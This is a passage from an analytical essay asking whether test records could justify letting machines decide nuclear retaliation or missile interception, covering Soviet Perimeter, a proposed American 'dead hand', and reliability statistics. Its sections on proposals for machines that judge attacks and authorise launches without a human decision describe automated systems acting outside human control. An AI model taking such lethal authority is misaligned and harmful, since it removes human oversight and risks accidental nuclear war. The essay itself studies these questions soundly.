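# Can testing justify machine authority over nuclear retaliation, missile defence and other lethal decisions?

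## What are second-strike and missile-defence systems, and where could a machine decide?

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack. Deterrence between nuclear powers rests largely on this threat, because a government has little to gain from striking first if it expects enough enemy weapons to survive and be used against it. Missile defence tries to destroy missiles or their warheads in flight. Both begin with detecting a launch, identifying the missiles and working out where they are heading, and both leave only minutes to do so. Militaries have used computers for parts of this work since the 1950s. The dispute is over how much more computers should do, and whether a good record in tests, most of them simulated, could justify letting a machine take the final decision alone.

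Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, links, procedures and people through which a government reaches a nuclear decision and sends out the order. American NC3 is by far the best documented. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that it includes more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Other countries build theirs differently, and some use the term differently too. In China it refers mainly to software, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025).

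*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the "always/never rule" for nuclear weapons: they must always work when the president orders their use, and never otherwise. A machine with launch authority could break this rule by retaliating when nobody has attacked (a false launch) or by failing to recognise or answer a real attack (a missed attack). Making a given system less prone to one of these errors generally makes it more prone to the other.

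### Why some weapons need a fast decision

The United States keeps nuclear weapons in missile silos, on submarines and on bombers. Silos cannot move and an enemy can locate them, so a president who waits for proof of an attack may lose the missiles inside. The alternative is to launch on warning, which means retaliating on the basis of sensor reports before any warhead has landed. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only a few minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. Detection, assessment, consultation, decision and transmission of the order must all fit within that time. Nobody can disable an intercontinental missile after launch, so a president who retaliates because of a false alarm cannot stop the missiles.

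An attacker does not know where a submarine on patrol is, so the submarine's missiles would survive a first strike, and the government can wait to see whether warheads land before deciding to retaliate. The submarine's weak point is communication, because seawater blocks most radio signals and the crew depends on very low frequency broadcasts. Commanders must decide quickly whether bombers should take off, since parked aircraft are easy targets, but can recall the bombers after takeoff.

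So the demand for speed comes mostly from weapons whose locations are known. The United States does not say whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first detonations or ride out the whole attack. Hays writes that US plans contain elements of all three and that the vagueness is deliberate. The Soviet Union built its partly automatic Perimeter system because of a separate worry, that an attack might kill everyone authorised to order retaliation.

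### From a heat signature to a launch order

Infrared satellites in high orbits detect the heat of a missile's engines while the missile is still climbing, which can be the first indication of a nuclear attack, according to SIPRI's *The Role of Space Systems in Nuclear Deterrence* (2023). Computers have distinguished rocket plumes from background clutter since the 1970s.

The most detailed public account of what happens next comes from an instruction that US Strategic Command, which commands US nuclear forces, issued in 2011 and later released with redactions. Newer procedures may have replaced it. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026, a different author from Hays) sets out the three jobs of a warning system. Detection means picking out an event from a background that includes aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means working out whether the event threatens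 the United States, its forces or its allies, and notification means passing the result to the command centres. An uneventful shift at the satellite base in Colorado brings between six and 20 missile launches, so much of the daily work is ruling out threats.

According to the instruction, the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted but never reduced to zero, and it is set differently for different users. Troops within reach of short-range missiles have very little time to take cover, so their commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster warnings. Warnings of an attack on North America must be as unambiguous as the system can make them.

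Minutes after the satellites, ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, England and elsewhere pick up the objects themselves. Software works out each weapon's path, likely point of impact and time remaining, and compares the tracks with intelligence databases. If the data cross preset thresholds, an alert goes up the chain automatically, as Saltini and colleagues describe.

People have to vouch for the result. At the stations that warn of shorter-range missiles, an operator must take two separate actions to release a report in peacetime, though a site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis. For North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, judges whether an attack is under way. The commander can draw on evidence that missile sensors don't measure. In Gulf Times' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches*, the analyst William Alberque explained that a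 Russian missile fired at a target near the Ukrainian city of Dnipro raised no concern about a nuclear attack because nobody had seen warheads being moved or other forces preparing. A machine with authority to make this judgement would also need that kind of evidence, or would have to judge without it.

If the warning still appears credible, officers hold a series of scripted conference calls, first to assess the data and then to coordinate a response. Only the president can order a nuclear strike. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card and chooses an option. Software helps to present the options and their consequences, and it can compose the coded order once he has chosen. The Pentagon's command centre sends that order over several channels at once. Crews check it against sealed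 codes, and two people must act together before a weapon can be used. Most US weapons also have electronic locks, which Hays notes were designed to slow the process down.

Machines therefore already advise by detecting, calculating and proposing, and they already help to execute by composing and carrying orders. Saltini and colleagues stress that machines do not decide to launch. If a machine had that authority, its own finding of an attack would trigger the order without a president's decision. If it also executed the order, it would replace the crews.

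The line between advising and deciding is less clear than this suggests, though. A president might keep the final say but receive a software warning of an attack that no officer has confirmed. If he has ten minutes left and no other information, the software has made much of the decision, even though he has formally given up no authority. Drawing on long experience as an Air Force general, Shanahan (2025) makes a related point in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, arguing that the launch decision comes at the end of a long process and that leaders may not know where in that process AI has shaped what they believe.

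### Why two kinds of sensor have to agree

US practice calls for "dual phenomenology": two sensors working on different physical principles, normally infrared and radar, must both indicate an attack. Two kinds are used because they tend to go wrong for different reasons. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can look like a rocket to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each kind of sensor gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the faults are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days.

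Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more real attacks. If each sensor catches 99% of real attacks, the two agree on only about 98% of them. The rule also delays the warning until the missiles rise into the radars' view, and it works only where both sensors cover the missiles' route. Hays points out that the United States has closed radars that faced south, which leaves it more exposed to missiles from that direction. The one-in-a-million figure no longer holds if the two streams of data share a component, such as a computer further down the line that can corrupt both.

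Accounts differ on which step requires two independent systems to have detected the threat. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only after both have detected it. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* applies the requirement to the retaliatory launch instead, and Hays thinks satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president. The looser reading, in which one system is enough for an alert, seems more plausible, since waiting for radar confirmation before giving the first notice would waste scarce minutes. Under either reading, a machine could apply the rule more strictly than people do, but it could not determine from the sensors' agreement alone whether both were right or both data streams had the same fault.

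### From detection to interception

Hayes explains that the upgraded early-warning radars in Greenland, England and California supply both attack warning to the nuclear command and tracking data to missile defence. Missile defence also uses more specialised radars. The American AN/TPY-2, for instance, has one mode for detecting missiles as they rise and another for guiding interceptors towards a descending warhead.

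Computers track objects routinely, but telling warheads from decoys is much harder. Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a balloon can follow the same path as a warhead, among spent rocket parts and debris. Algorithms sort these objects by whatever differences the sensors can measure, and the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI to improve the sorting.

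A fire-control computer then works out which interceptors can reach which objects, and by when. A person or a machine must decide how many to fire at each target and how many to keep for the next wave. In a large raid these calculations change by the second, and no crew could do them by hand. Depending on the system and the mode the crew has set, the crew either must approve each shot or can only stop it. In the last seconds of flight, the interceptor steers itself to the target.

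Full machine authority would be a smaller step in missile defence than in nuclear retaliation, often requiring only a change of mode. The consequences of errors also differ. Firing an interceptor at a target that isn't there usually wastes only the interceptor, though firing one at an airliner is a disaster. Holding fire is also dangerous, because a warhead that gets through may destroy a city. In nuclear retaliation, by contrast, a president who holds fire when in doubt at least cannot start a nuclear war by mistake.

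### What counts as autonomous

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention ..." (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition dates from 2012, and a 2023 revision left it almost unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person, so the change looks minor. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

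The more familiar terms place a human in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop the weapon but need not approve anything. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the first role to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which count as autonomous despite the supervisor. Su and colleagues found no shared understanding of the loop terms among states.

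Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. It is semi-autonomous in use because its operator makes the final decision on each target, but a change of orders could quickly make it autonomous.

These definitions depend on who selects the target, so they suit an interceptor well but fit nuclear retaliation rather poorly. In a retaliatory strike, planners may have chosen the targets years before, and the machine would decide whether to fire at all. Read literally, the definitions might class a system that launched automatically at a list of targets drawn up by humans as semi-autonomous, which is surely not what anyone means by keeping a person in control.

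### What a test record is made of

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the work of showing that a system is fit for service. Suppose a program has the authority to declare that a nuclear attack is under way. Its specification requires an alarm within 60 seconds of any salvo of ten or more missiles, and no more than one false alarm in 10,000 simulated quiet days. Testing means running the program on those days and on simulated attacks, and recording what it does. Suppose it catches every salvo in time and gives one false alarm, during unusual solar glare. Evaluation means interpreting those results, including judging whether the false alarm was bad luck or a sign of a weakness that will recur. Verification checks the program against its specification, which it meets. Validation checks whether a program built to that specification is fit for the real job. This one may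 well fail validation, because an enemy could open with three missiles aimed at the capital, and the specification only requires an alarm for ten or more.

The US Department of Defense requires proof of performance and reliability "under realistic conditions" for autonomous weapons in general. An interceptor crew can fire at a real target missile, but nobody can stage a nuclear attack on the United States, and Shanahan writes that no current simulation captures the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. Before a government could let a machine decide whether to launch, the machine's test record would have to put a limit on how often it would launch when there was no attack and how often it would miss a real one. The record would also have to give some reason to believe those limits would hold in conditions unlike any in the tests.

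## Why would a state let a machine decide?

The case for automatic retaliation starts with flight times. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have needed hours to reach the United States, whereas a land-based missile needs about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one about 15, according to *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), a much-discussed argument for an automatic American system. Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, estimated that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning, review the options and choose, while also trying to reach a bunker or an aircraft. The other steps therefore take up about 20 of the land-based missile's 30 minutes. If they took as long in a submarine attack, the president would have no time to decide.

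In 1992, General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet rocket forces, described the Soviet timetable for responding to a missile attack to American researchers working under a Pentagon contract (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995). Satellites could detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders did not treat the attack as confirmed until radar had established the missiles' path, about 14 minutes before impact. The order to retaliate took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. That left almost 13 minutes to decide and to get the missiles away. Korobushin thought this was enough even if the leaders took more than ten minutes to decide.

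Automation had already cut the sending of the order to seconds, so a machine could save time mainly in judging the evidence and making the decision. Saving time on the evidence does not have to mean taking the decision away from people. General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the Soviet General Staff from 1964 to 1990, said in an interview published by the National Security Archive that modern warning systems and missiles ready in seconds left time to gather a whole quorum of decision makers. Without them, there would have been only a minute or two to decide. Short flight times are thus a good reason to automate the steps around the decision. They are a reason to automate the decision itself only if the attack would arrive before anyone could judge it and if waiting would cost the country its ability to retaliate. (Interception is different, since a shield such as the planned American Golden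 Dome would have to fire while the missiles were still in flight.)

Lowther and McGiffin think new weapons are bringing that point closer. They quote an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who said a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes from launch to impact. But at five times the speed of sound, a missile covers only about 550 kilometres in that time, so it would have to come from near the coast. Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that submarines carrying cruise missiles had posed this danger to Washington for decades. He added that Russia's new intercontinental glide vehicles are slower than ordinary missiles over a long path and so give leaders more time. He is right about flight time, but gliders also fly lower, so ground radars detect them later.

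### Killing the leaders first

Decapitation is a first strike that kills a country's leaders, or cuts them off from their forces, before they can order retaliation. Soviet leaders had reason to fear it. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive that put them on the American target list, and Pentagon officials leaked that part so that Moscow would know. The United States then prepared to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany. David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the Cold War arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that the Kremlin thought these missiles could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. Korobushin's timetable allowed more time than that for the decision alone.

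The Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official who joined Korobushin's interview, concluded that the Pershings' only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. Such an attack would have left most of the Soviet arsenal intact, but perhaps nobody alive with the authority to use it. A government can prepare for a decapitation strike by making decisions faster. It can also arrange for other people or a machine to take over the authority to retaliate if its leaders are killed.

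### A threat that carries itself out

A leader who survives the attack would have little reason to retaliate. The threat of retaliation was supposed to prevent the attack, and it has failed. Carrying it out now would kill millions of people without bringing anyone back, and it might provoke another strike. An enemy who expects the leader to see this may doubt the threat from the start. Strategists call this a commitment problem. The threat would be more believable if the leader were bound in advance to carry it out, and a machine that retaliates automatically would create that commitment.

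Deterrence requires more certain retaliation in a crisis where each side expects the other to strike first than it does in peacetime, so the commitment argument is much stronger in such a crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker values a successful first strike at 1, peace at 0 and the destruction of its own cities at −20. If it expects retaliation with probability *p*, attacking is worth (1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 1 − 21*p*. This is negative for any *p* above about 5%, so a human leader who might well retaliate is enough to deter it, and a machine adds nothing. But if the attacker believes that the other side is about to strike, and values waiting at −15, attacking now looks better than waiting unless *p* is above about 76%.

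Some supporters of automation also argue that people are bad at this decision. Lowther and McGiffin write that American presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would face the choice for the first time during a real attack. Soviet engineers took a similar view of the operators of their warning satellites. The original plan gave operators a visual channel for assessing the situation themselves, but the designers later removed it (Ryabikhin 2019, *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*). They argued that highly qualified professionals had written the algorithm and that it had been repeatedly verified, while an operator had less training and might be upset. The operator could still object to an automatic warning. The designers' argument relies on testing, so it holds only as far as the verification covered the situations the system would meet.

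### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union built a system partly on these lines. Its official name was Perimeter, and it is often called the Dead Hand. In Hoffman's account, a Soviet leader who received warning of an attack could switch Perimeter on and so pass the decision to three or four duty officers in a concrete sphere deep underground outside Moscow. The officers had a checklist with three conditions:

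- The leadership had switched the system on.
- All communication with the Kremlin and the military commanders had stopped.
- Seismic and other sensors showed that nuclear weapons were exploding.

If all three conditions held, the officers had the authority to fire the command rockets, which would fly over the nuclear missiles and radio launch orders to them.

The fullest public description of the relay comes from Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst and former American missile launch officer. He interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and he checked key details with American officials. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent a message containing part of the unlock codes to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station transmitted a launch order to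 a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and one of them launched from its silo towards a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

Blair wrote that in a war the command rockets would have flown over all the Soviet missile fields for about 30 minutes, and the missiles would have fired without any action by their crews. The 1984 exercise showed that the chain from radio station to missile could work, but it could not test how well the sensors would recognise a nuclear attack, because there was no attack to detect.

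### Whether people remained in it

Accounts differ on what the people in the bunker were for. Hoffman says Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic version, decided it was too risky to trust computers with the decision, and added officers who could refuse, as a "human firewall". *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, on his website, puts their number at three. Blair also describes a small team at the radio station, but says it only carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else was automated. It is not clear from his account that the team had anything to decide.

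The Soviet participants contradict each other too. General Korobushin told the Americans that light, radioactivity and excess air pressure would together trigger the rockets, with no need for anyone to push a button. Asked whether an earthquake might set the system off, he said it was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues the following year that he and his staff had designed the sensor trigger and that his institute's director and a senior party official had approved it. Surikov said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and that nobody ever built it.

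Danilevich also said that the General Staff had dropped the idea because it could start a nuclear war by accident. Yet earlier in the same interview he had described a command missile that would launch once seismic readings indicated a massive strike. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) do not settle whether the automatic trigger was deployed, but they note that several interviewees said it was. Kataev's testimony may explain some of the confusion. As Rijmenants (2010) summarises it, the centre could directly order the launch of the command rockets, or the sensors could launch them after the centre had lifted a block.

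The witnesses largely agree about the command rockets but disagree about whether sensors alone could launch them. Hoffman's version seems the most likely because it fits both Surikov's story of a rejected design and Danilevich's reason for rejecting it. But Korobushin was in a position to know, and all these accounts are memories of a secret programme.

There is even less evidence about the system today. Ryabikhin cites the Russian defence ministry's website, which dates Perimeter's introduction to 1986, and a 2011 newspaper interview in which the commander of the rocket forces confirmed that it was still on combat duty. Retired general Viktor Yesin later said that Russia had modernised it, according to a news agency report translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* Ryabikhin also mentions unconfirmed claims that its central component uses AI. None of these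 sources establishes whether a launch still requires an officer's decision.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In a 2019 article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther, who teaches deterrence strategy, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired colonel, proposed an American system that would go further than Perimeter. It would detect an attack, assess it, choose among responses that the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces to carry out the chosen one. Perimeter was for a case in which the leaders could no longer command, while the American system could also act when the president was alive and well but had run out of time.

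They considered three alternatives. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, such as missiles moved by road and rail. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent. Or it could station missiles close to its adversaries, leaving them as little time to respond as Washington had, so that they might agree to arms control. They thought all three had serious drawbacks, but so did AI. They called it "no panacea" and noted that a program can learn Go by playing it repeatedly, whereas nuclear war offers no such practice. They were mainly concerned that existing plans did nothing about the shrinking time for a decision.

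In the more specific 2024 version, the president would work through a range of attack scenarios with advisers soon after an election and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning and show the president the pre-selected response that best matched the attack. In automatic mode, the system would itself match the attack to a response and authorise the strike. The president could switch to automatic in a crisis and tell the adversary about the switch. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree before data moved forward, and a person would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

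The president would have decided beforehand how to respond to a certain kind of attack, but the machine would decide whether such an attack was happening, and false launches come from getting that wrong. Lowther and McGiffin's claim that the president's advance choices avoid giving AI decision-making authority is therefore only half true. The rule about disagreement also has a gap. If the algorithms disagree when the president is dead or has two minutes left, the system depends on the human judgement it was meant to do without. Algorithms that agree may still share a fault in the data. Certain retaliation would deter most in a crisis, but Blair thought the risk of Perimeter launching by accident was also higher then.

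O'Brien objects that a machine would have to rely on unreliable evidence. Every piece on a Go board is visible, but before a nuclear war an enemy would feed false data to American sensors, and once fighting began it would attack the sensors and the links between them. A system that reacted to every lost signal could launch by mistake, while one that tolerated such losses might do no better than the people it had replaced.

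### Other ways to make retaliation certain

The most important reply is that a country can wait to retaliate if its weapons will survive an attack. O'Brien notes that the United States always has missile submarines at sea. Danilevich described the same solution on the Soviet side, with a reserve of submarines and mobile missiles and several command centres able to send the order. Soviet planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage. Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike. But automatic retaliation would not save those people either, because it cannot stop missiles already on their way. It would mainly save weapons in silos, and might destroy some enemy weapons that had not yet been fired.

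The argument that submarines would survive to retaliate is weaker for a country without a dependable submarine force. Surikov said that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not believe their forces and communications could survive an attack and still respond effectively, if at all. Even a state whose submarines would survive must decide who gives the order if its leaders are dead.

Governments have dealt with that by giving officers authority in advance. Blair reports that American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. The conditions closely resembled Perimeter's, except that a commander took the place of the automatic apparatus. Delegation lets more people start a nuclear war, and Blair wanted the president to revoke the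 authority.

Each British prime minister writes sealed orders, known as the letters of last resort, to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who would open them only if an attack had destroyed the government. A letter can order retaliation, forbid it or leave the choice to the commander. O'Brien suggests that the United States could also use sealed orders, or could give the president more time by restoring mid-air refuelling to the next Air Force One. A leader can therefore choose a response in advance without a machine to carry it out. The commander of a hidden submarine can also take time to find out whether the country has really been destroyed.

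These measures deal with most of the problems that Lowther and McGiffin raise. Submarines reduce the need for speed, and delegation or sealed orders preserve the authority to retaliate if the leaders are killed. None of these measures guarantees that an officer will obey. The case for removing people from the decision entirely therefore rests on the commitment argument and on the belief that a machine would judge the evidence better. Several nuclear states have since pledged to keep humans in the decision, which suggests that they do not find this case strong enough.

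### Why the Soviet system stayed secret

A commitment deters only an enemy who knows about it, and Moscow kept Perimeter secret. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet communications expert who worked on the system in 1984, told Hoffman that the secrecy had been a mistake. Hoffman guesses that Soviet leaders feared the United States would target the system if it found out, but admits he has no proof. Lowther and McGiffin suggest that Washington learned about Perimeter and then signalled that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. Hoffman says that Americans did not know about it until after the Soviet collapse. If he is right, Perimeter cannot have deterred the United States during the Cold War, and its history is not evidence that an automatic threat works.

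Yarynich and another participant, Zheleznyakov, gave the journalist Nicholas Thompson a different explanation, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*: the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who feared decapitation might launch on a doubtful warning rather than lose the chance to retaliate. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait for proof, because retaliation would follow even if he died. The system could serve this purpose in secret, since the people who needed to know about it were in Moscow. Reducing the risk of launching on a false alarm is also the best argument for such a system, but that benefit is possible with officers still in the bunker, as long as a leader with only a few minutes to decide trusts the system enough not to launch.

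## How reliable would the machine have to be, and how many tests would show it?

A small chance of error on each decision adds up when a machine stays in service for decades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gives a machine the authority to retaliate for 50 years, and that ten times a year the sensors report something that might be an attack. Nearly all of these alarms are false, and the machine has to recognise that. If it wrongly launches at one false alarm in 10,000, the chance that it starts a nuclear war by mistake at some point during the 500 alarms is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5%.

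To keep the total chance below 1 in 1,000 across 500 alarms, the chance per alarm would have to be below about two in a million. At ten alarms a year, that is 1 in 50,000 a year. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest a limit 200 times stricter: nuclear states could agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch under 1 in 10 million a year, whatever mix of people and machines they use. They base this on reactor safety, where the US regulator set a goal in 1986 of less than one large release of radioactivity per million years of reactor operation.

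### How sure is sure enough?

The standard can also be put as a question about a single alarm: how probable must an attack be before acting is the better choice? Let B be the harm that acting averts if the attack is real, and C the harm that acting causes if it is not. If the probability of attack is *q*, acting averts *q*B on average and causes (1 − *q*)C. Acting is better only when

*q* > C / (B + C).

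For retaliation, C is the harm from a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. B is much smaller, since retaliating saves little beyond the missiles still in their silos. If C is 100 times B, the threshold is 100/101, or about 99%. A country with submarines at sea loses little by waiting, so its B is smaller still, and if C is 1,000 times B, the threshold is 99.9%. A country that expects to lose its whole arsenal could argue for a larger B, but even if B is a tenth of C, the threshold is 91%.

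For interception, the same formula gives a much lower threshold. A wrong shot usually wastes one interceptor. Even if every wrong shot brought down an airliner with 300 people aboard, and every right one saved 100,000 people in a city, the threshold would be 300/100,300, or about 0.3%.

### Why 99.9% accuracy is not enough

Suppose the machine recognises 99.9% of real attacks and dismisses 99.9% of false alarms. If real attacks are rare, the probability that a reported attack is real is far below 99.9%.

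If one alarm in 10,000 is real, then ten million alarms include 1,000 real ones, and the machine detects 999 of them. The other 9,999,000 are false, and it wrongly reports one in 1,000 of those, or 9,999, as attacks. So it reports an attack 10,998 times and is right 999 times, or about 9%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which combines the strength of new evidence with how likely the event was beforehand.

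A 9% chance of attack is far below the 99% threshold for retaliation but far above the 0.3% threshold for firing an interceptor. The same detector could therefore be good enough for missile defence but far too unreliable for launching a second strike. In the 50-year example, it would have about a 39% chance of at least one false launch.

For an attack to be 99% likely when the machine reports one, the machine could mistake only about one false alarm in a million for an attack. That is close to the two in a million needed to keep the 50-year risk below 1 in 1,000. The agreement is partly luck, because both figures come from invented inputs.

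The result depends heavily on how likely an attack was to begin with. In a severe crisis, when perhaps one alarm in 100 would be real, the same detector's report would mean a 91% chance of attack. The missile sensors cannot supply that starting figure, so somebody has to. A machine that assumed a crisis when there was none would overstate the chance of attack about ten times.

### Can better deterrence pay for false launches?

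A supporter of automatic retaliation has a good objection to the threshold. The threshold is based on the harms at the moment of the alarm, when deterrence has already failed, but the machine is meant to help earlier, by making an attack less likely.

The calculation can include this objection. If a real attack and a false launch would lead to equally bad nuclear wars, automation is worthwhile only when it lowers the yearly chance of attack by more than it raises the yearly chance of a false launch. In the example, ten alarms a year, of which one in 10,000 is real, give a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of attack. If people would never launch by mistake, a machine that launches at one false alarm in 10,000 adds another 1 in 1,000 chance of war, so it would have to prevent every attack just to keep the total chance of war the same. A machine that launches at two false alarms in a million adds only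 1 in 50,000, so it would lower the total if it prevented more than one attack in 50.

So a reliable enough machine would need only a modest gain in deterrence. But no test of the machine can measure that gain, because it depends on what an enemy believes. The gain may also be close to zero. With the payoffs in the earlier example of the commitment problem, any chance of retaliation above 5% deterred a peacetime attacker, and a human leader easily provides that.

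The comparison also needs a figure for how often people would launch by mistake, since automation adds only the false launches that people would not have made, but there is no good figure. Even the American figures for the opposite failure, in which a valid order is not carried out, are incomplete. According to Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, US Strategic Command estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out, but the calculations of weapon reliability do not include this estimate, so the overall probability that an order would work is unknown.

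### The rule of three

How many trials would show that the machine's false-launch chance is below two in a million? The best possible result is that it never fails. If its true chance of failure is *p* and the trials are independent, it passes *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester wants enough trials that a machine at or above the limit would pass them all at most 5% of the time, so

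(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is about −*p*, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that *p* is no more than two in a million would take about 1.5 million trials without a false launch. Showing that it is within Saltini and Pan's ceiling would take 300 million.

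Missed attacks are much easier to test for, since deterrence can tolerate more of them. About 300 simulated attacks without a miss would show a miss rate below 1%, at least for the kinds of attack tested.

The rule applies equally to people. In roughly 65 years of missile warning, no country has launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm, but that record alone rules out only a rate of such launches above about 5% a year. A supporter of automation can fairly say that human reliability has never been shown to meet this standard either.

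At ten real alarms a year, 1.5 million trials would take 150,000 years, so nearly all of them would have to be simulated. Computers can manage the number. If each simulated alarm ran for ten minutes, a thousand simulators would finish in under two weeks. The difficulty is in three conditions that the formula takes for granted:

- The trials must be independent. Running one scenario a thousand times with trivial changes tells the tester little more than running it once.
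- They must be representative, with each sort of alarm turning up as often as it would in service. Whether simulated alarms can be representative is a separate and harder question.
- Something must decide correctly, for every trial, what the machine should have done. Engineers call this the test oracle. If it wrongly passes even a few false launches in a million, it can hide the very errors the test is looking for.

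A good machine could also fail the test. One whose true rate was exactly two in a million would have a 5% chance of getting through 1.5 million trials without a false launch. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about one in 14 million. The alternative is to run more trials and allow some failures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on testing AI systems, considers a system whose true failure rate is about half the permitted one, and limits both the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. With those risks set at 5% and 10%, the example needs about 13 million trials, and the machine could pass with as many as 17 false launches. The statistics are sound, but it is hard to imagine a government accepting a machine that had made 17 false launches in testing.

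### What aircraft engineers found

Aviation has long faced this problem, and its usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) worked out what it would take to test software to roughly that level. They listed "nuclear-warhead arming" among the uses they had in mind.

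Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means one failure every ten billion hours on average. Seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

Engineers normally fix faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also tried extrapolating from the rate of improvement. One program from an earlier experiment failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

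Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing each one helps less. In one command-and-control system the paper describes, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems that another researcher had examined, about a third of the faults each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of running. Any fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

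If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, and the program then runs for some time without failing, it has an even chance of failing within the next period of the same length. A thousand hours without failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand, and are far too few to support a prediction of a billion.

Butler and Finelli describe an exception that suits a launch machine rather well. Engineers can demonstrate these levels of reliability in a feasible test if the system rarely receives inputs and can be tested much faster than real time. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing to their target would take only 16 days. They thought the exception had little practical use, because real-time systems such as flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second and checking each answer often takes longer than producing it.

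A machine that judges ten alarms a year seems to be such a slow system. It would not be if it also watched the raw sensor data for signs of a launch, because it would then make many decisions every second, and each quiet second would be another chance of error. If the tests ran no faster than real time, they would again take 150,000 years, divided by the number of copies the testers could run. So the 1993 limit does not by itself rule out testing a launch machine in simulation, but it means that nearly all the evidence would have to be simulated.

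### Why several programs don't escape the limit

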